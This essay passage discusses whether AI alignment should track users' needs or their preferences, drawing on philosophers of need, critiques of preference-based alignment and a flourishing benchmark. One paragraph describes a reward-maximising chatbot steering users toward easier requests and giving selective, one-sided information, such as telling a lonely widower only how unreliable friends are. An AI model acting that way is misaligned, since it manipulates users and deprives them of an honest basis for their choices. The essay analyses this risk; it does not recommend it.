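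The philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential account of this difference in his essay "Claims of Need". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, Wiggins thought that, in the sense that matters morally, people need whatever they must have to avoid harm. Brian Barry had argued that a need always serves some further purpose, as when Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn. On Barry's view, the woman needs insulin to stay alive, and only the purpose matters. Someone who thinks preferences are enough could add that people should choose their own purposes. Wiggins answered that in cases like the insulin one, avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means, which is why it would be odd to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for.

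*To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) spells out Wiggins's account. Roughly, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they come to no harm. This fits the woman's need for insulin, since she can't stay well without it. It fits the man's need to have his headache examined less well, because he might not have a bleed, or might survive one by luck. Colton considers the account inadequate and argues that people also need things that reduce danger, such as seat belts, even though they might come to no harm without them. Suppose one in ten people with such a headache has a bleed. Nine would have been fine staying in bed, but all ten needed an examination. A chatbot can therefore tell the man that he needs an examination without knowing whether he has a bleed.

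### Companionship from a chatbot

Suppose a widower spends every evening with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend, and turns down invitations because he prefers it. David Braybrooke's list of basic needs includes companionship, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough's includes "significant primary relationships". But people can meet the same need in different ways. Everyone needs recreation, and some people get it from music while others get it only from walking in the mountains. The widower could likewise say that he gets his companionship from a chatbot.

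Whether he is right depends partly on facts. If people like him became ill or depressed more often when they relied on a chatbot than when they saw friends, that would be evidence that the chatbot doesn't meet the need. But someone could also argue that he can't get companionship from a program that is unable to care about him, and more data about his health wouldn't settle that.

The answer also depends on how good a person's life has to be before their needs count as met. David Miller considers people harmed if they can't live a minimally decent life by the standards of their society. Colton thinks the ordinary idea of need sets a higher standard, because when we hear that a friend's life is only so-so, we still ask what is missing. A healthy widower with a job and a chatbot might meet Miller's standard but not Colton's. If he can no longer stop wanting the chatbot, Harry Frankfurt's account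 suggests that he may now need it, as an addict may need a drug, because losing it would harm him.

The woman with diabetes would probably change her mind if she learned one fact. The widower may already know everything relevant and still prefer the chatbot, so it is much harder to call his preference a mistake.

### Four preferentist theses

The field of AI alignment tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most work in the field relies on some combination of four "preferentist" claims about preferences. It objects to each claim and suggests alternatives.

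| Preferentist thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a numerical score can represent | People make systematic mistakes, and some of their values don't fit on one scale | Model how people with limited time weigh their reasons |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and AI systems should be judged by this standard | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable | Build systems with limited scope, or ones that can reason about norms |
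| An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and conflict between situations | Use the standard of a good assistant |
| An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable | Use standards that the people affected agree on |

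The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes. A more general version multiplies each option's value to the person, U, by a number β for how reliably they choose the better option. But changing the signs of both β and U leaves every predicted choice the same. The model therefore predicts the same choices for someone who reliably picks what they value and someone who has the opposite values but reliably picks the option they value less.

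This is an extreme case, but milder versions are common. When the man with the headache goes back to bed, he may care more about sleep than survival, or he may want to live and be making a mistake. We can't tell which from his choice alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make mistakes because they are using limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

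The objection that some values don't fit on one scale applies to choices such as staying in a democracy and risking poverty or moving to a richer country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding £100 to one option would decide the matter, but here it doesn't. A form with a "tie" button would record both states of mind the same way.

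Defenders of expected utility reply that people who can't rank their options can be exploited. Someone who can't rank staying in her country against moving abroad might accept an offer to move and then pay £100 to return, leaving her where she started but £100 poorer. However, she can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than an option she has already turned down. The deeper problem for a developer who cares about needs is that expected utility theory explains how to get what one prefers but not whether it is worth preferring. If the woman with diabetes wants lemonade above all else, nothing in the theory counts against her drinking it.

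Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. For the man with the headache, the obvious model is a nurse on a telephone helpline. Whether he likes the call is a minor consideration. A good nurse asks when the pain began and whether his neck is stiff, then tells him to go to hospital even if he hoped to hear something else.

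The proposal works well here because nursing already has standards developed over many years. A general-purpose chatbot may act as a nurse, a tutor and a drinking companion within an hour, and it is less clear what a good chatbot would do for the widower. Role standards also don't always refer to needs. A good librarian finds the book a reader asked for whether or not the reader needs it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive case for any one claim. They still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

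### What researchers mean by values

Smart and colleagues started partly from this critique, and their review of 94 papers found that it describes the field well. Of those papers, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. Some 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% didn't name a group whose values they meant.

The reviewers searched for papers that cited four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so a high figure for preferences was likely. The papers also date from 2016 to 2024. Some of the percentages are rough because the reviewers often disagreed. They agreed on 86% of papers about whether values meant preferences or principles, and on 75% about whether a paper defined values at all, with a kappa of only 0.22 for the second question. The review reports overall agreement of about 85%, but its figures for individual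 questions average about 70%.

Leaving values undefined can be reasonable. One of the papers, on controlling models more capable than people, states that there is "No need to solve human values" before making such a model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Almost everyone's values rule out catastrophe, so defining them precisely would add little. Leaving them undefined doesn't work for everyday advice, where what people value and what they need may differ.

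### The case for preferences

Developers can observe people's choices, but to identify their needs they must first adopt a theory of what people need. Soper's *A Theory of Human Need*, a discussion of Doyal and Gough's book of the same name, describes a dilemma for such theories. Few people object to a theory that includes only the need to avoid serious harm, but it gives little guidance. If a theory specifies exactly what people need, critics can accuse it of imposing one culture's way of life on everyone. What people count as needs also changes, and many now include refrigerators and internet access. Sceptics suspect that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

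A stronger reason to rely on preferences is respect for people's authority over their own lives. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who must choose between a larger library and exercise equipment, and who want the library. The equipment would serve their health, which is a need, while the library only serves their aims as scholars. It would still be strange for an outsider to insist on the equipment, because the scholars know how much each matters to them and will live with the result. So a need doesn't always outweigh something a person only wants.

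Judging AI by users' needs instead of their preferences may also give developers too much power. A company that decides what its users need can impose one view of a good life on millions of people, and it has a financial interest in concluding that they need more of its product. When preferences are the standard, users can reject an answer they dislike without having to win an argument about what is good for them. If the company can reply that the answer is what they need, their complaint no longer counts as evidence that something has gone wrong.

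These are good reasons not to override people's choices, but they are weaker reasons to train on annotators' preferences. Respecting the scholars means letting them choose for themselves. A paid annotator who prefers the dark-room reply has no authority to choose for the man with the headache. Developers also already make many of the decisions when they write the instructions and choose the annotators.

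Attention to needs does not have to be paternalistic either, in the sense of overriding a person's choice for their own good. A chatbot that tells the man he needs to go to hospital leaves him free to stay at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that several theories of need, including Braybrooke's and Doyal and Gough's, let people in need help decide what they need. The objection that attention to needs is paternalistic has more force if the widower's chatbot refuses to talk after half an hour because the company has decided that he should see his friends.

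### What people would choose if they knew more

A middle view, between counting every preference and letting experts decide, is that a person's informed preferences should count. Under this view, the scholars can still choose the library, since they understand what they are giving up. It also explains why the man shouldn't get the reply he wants. He presumably prefers staying alive to a night's sleep, and would choose the hospital if he knew what the headache could mean.

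Getting an informed preference from him takes one sentence about bleeds around the brain and a second question about what he wants to do. In the imaginary shop, a developer could wait to ask customers until they had learned whether their television met the requirement. The widower is harder to inform because he would have to spend months with the chatbot and months with friends, and either could change what he wants. He might find people tiring after a winter alone with the chatbot, or find the chatbot dull after a winter with friends. Both preferences would be informed by experience, so information alone wouldn't show which one should count.

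Somebody also has to choose which facts to present and how. If the chatbot chooses, the developer's choice of reward matters again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that tries to maximise its reward across many conversations has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easier to satisfy. Such a system could give the widower accurate information about how unreliable friends are and leave out the other facts.

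Developers can't inform every user about everything, so they would have to predict what a better-informed person would want. This brings back the problem of power, because a company could describe any decision it made for its users as what they would have wanted. One safeguard is for the chatbot to state the missing fact and let the user decide, though the prediction would still affect what the user hears.

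*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are fairly good at defining rational principles but bad at acting on them, so alignment should rely less on observed choices and more on principles stated in advance. When calm, the man might readily agree that a chatbot should send anyone with his symptoms to hospital. Whoever writes the principles could get them wrong, but other people can read a written principle and object to it, which is much harder with a reward model.

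### A benchmark for human flourishing

Some researchers have tried to avoid preferences by scoring models on well-being. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Their framework is based mainly on the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, but they added faith as a separate dimension. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a main component of it.

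About 70% of the questions have a fixed answer, and most of those come from MMLU, the multiple-choice test in which experts found many faulty questions. The health questions, for example, cover anatomy, medicine and nutrition. The other questions ask for advice, and language models acting as experts mark the answers against 25 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the advice is actionable. The models also score each answer on any other dimensions it touches on, so advice about retirement savings that mentions talking to family members gets a score for relationships too.

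The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of these three parts:

dimension score = (fixed-answer score × advice score × score on other topics' answers)^(1/3)

The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. Low scores pull a geometric mean down more than an ordinary average, so a model can't make up for bad advice about health with excellent advice about money. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall, below the team's target of 90. It scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts for faith, and their geometric mean is 43. Without faith it would have scored about 78 overall, so including this one contested dimension lowered its overall score by about six points.

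The detailed results give reason to doubt the automated judges. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, answered 23% of the fixed-answer health questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, while o3 answered 78% correctly. Yet the judges scored Llama's health advice at 88 and o3's at 92. A good test of health advice should probably separate these models by more than four points, even though everyday advice doesn't require much anatomy. The fixed-answer questions have problems too. GPT-4o mini got 6% of the character questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the format or the marking.

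A rubric based on research into good lives has one clear advantage over votes, because it can credit advice that a user would dislike. But the benchmark replaces the user's opinion of an answer with a language model's, so it still uses an opinion in place of evidence about wellbeing, which it was meant to avoid. Hilliard and colleagues list a comparison with human judges as future work. They also acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would mean following them over time. The Global Flourishing Study, from which they took their definitions, already follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries, though not to compare chatbots. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to different models and ask them similar questions about their lives several months later.
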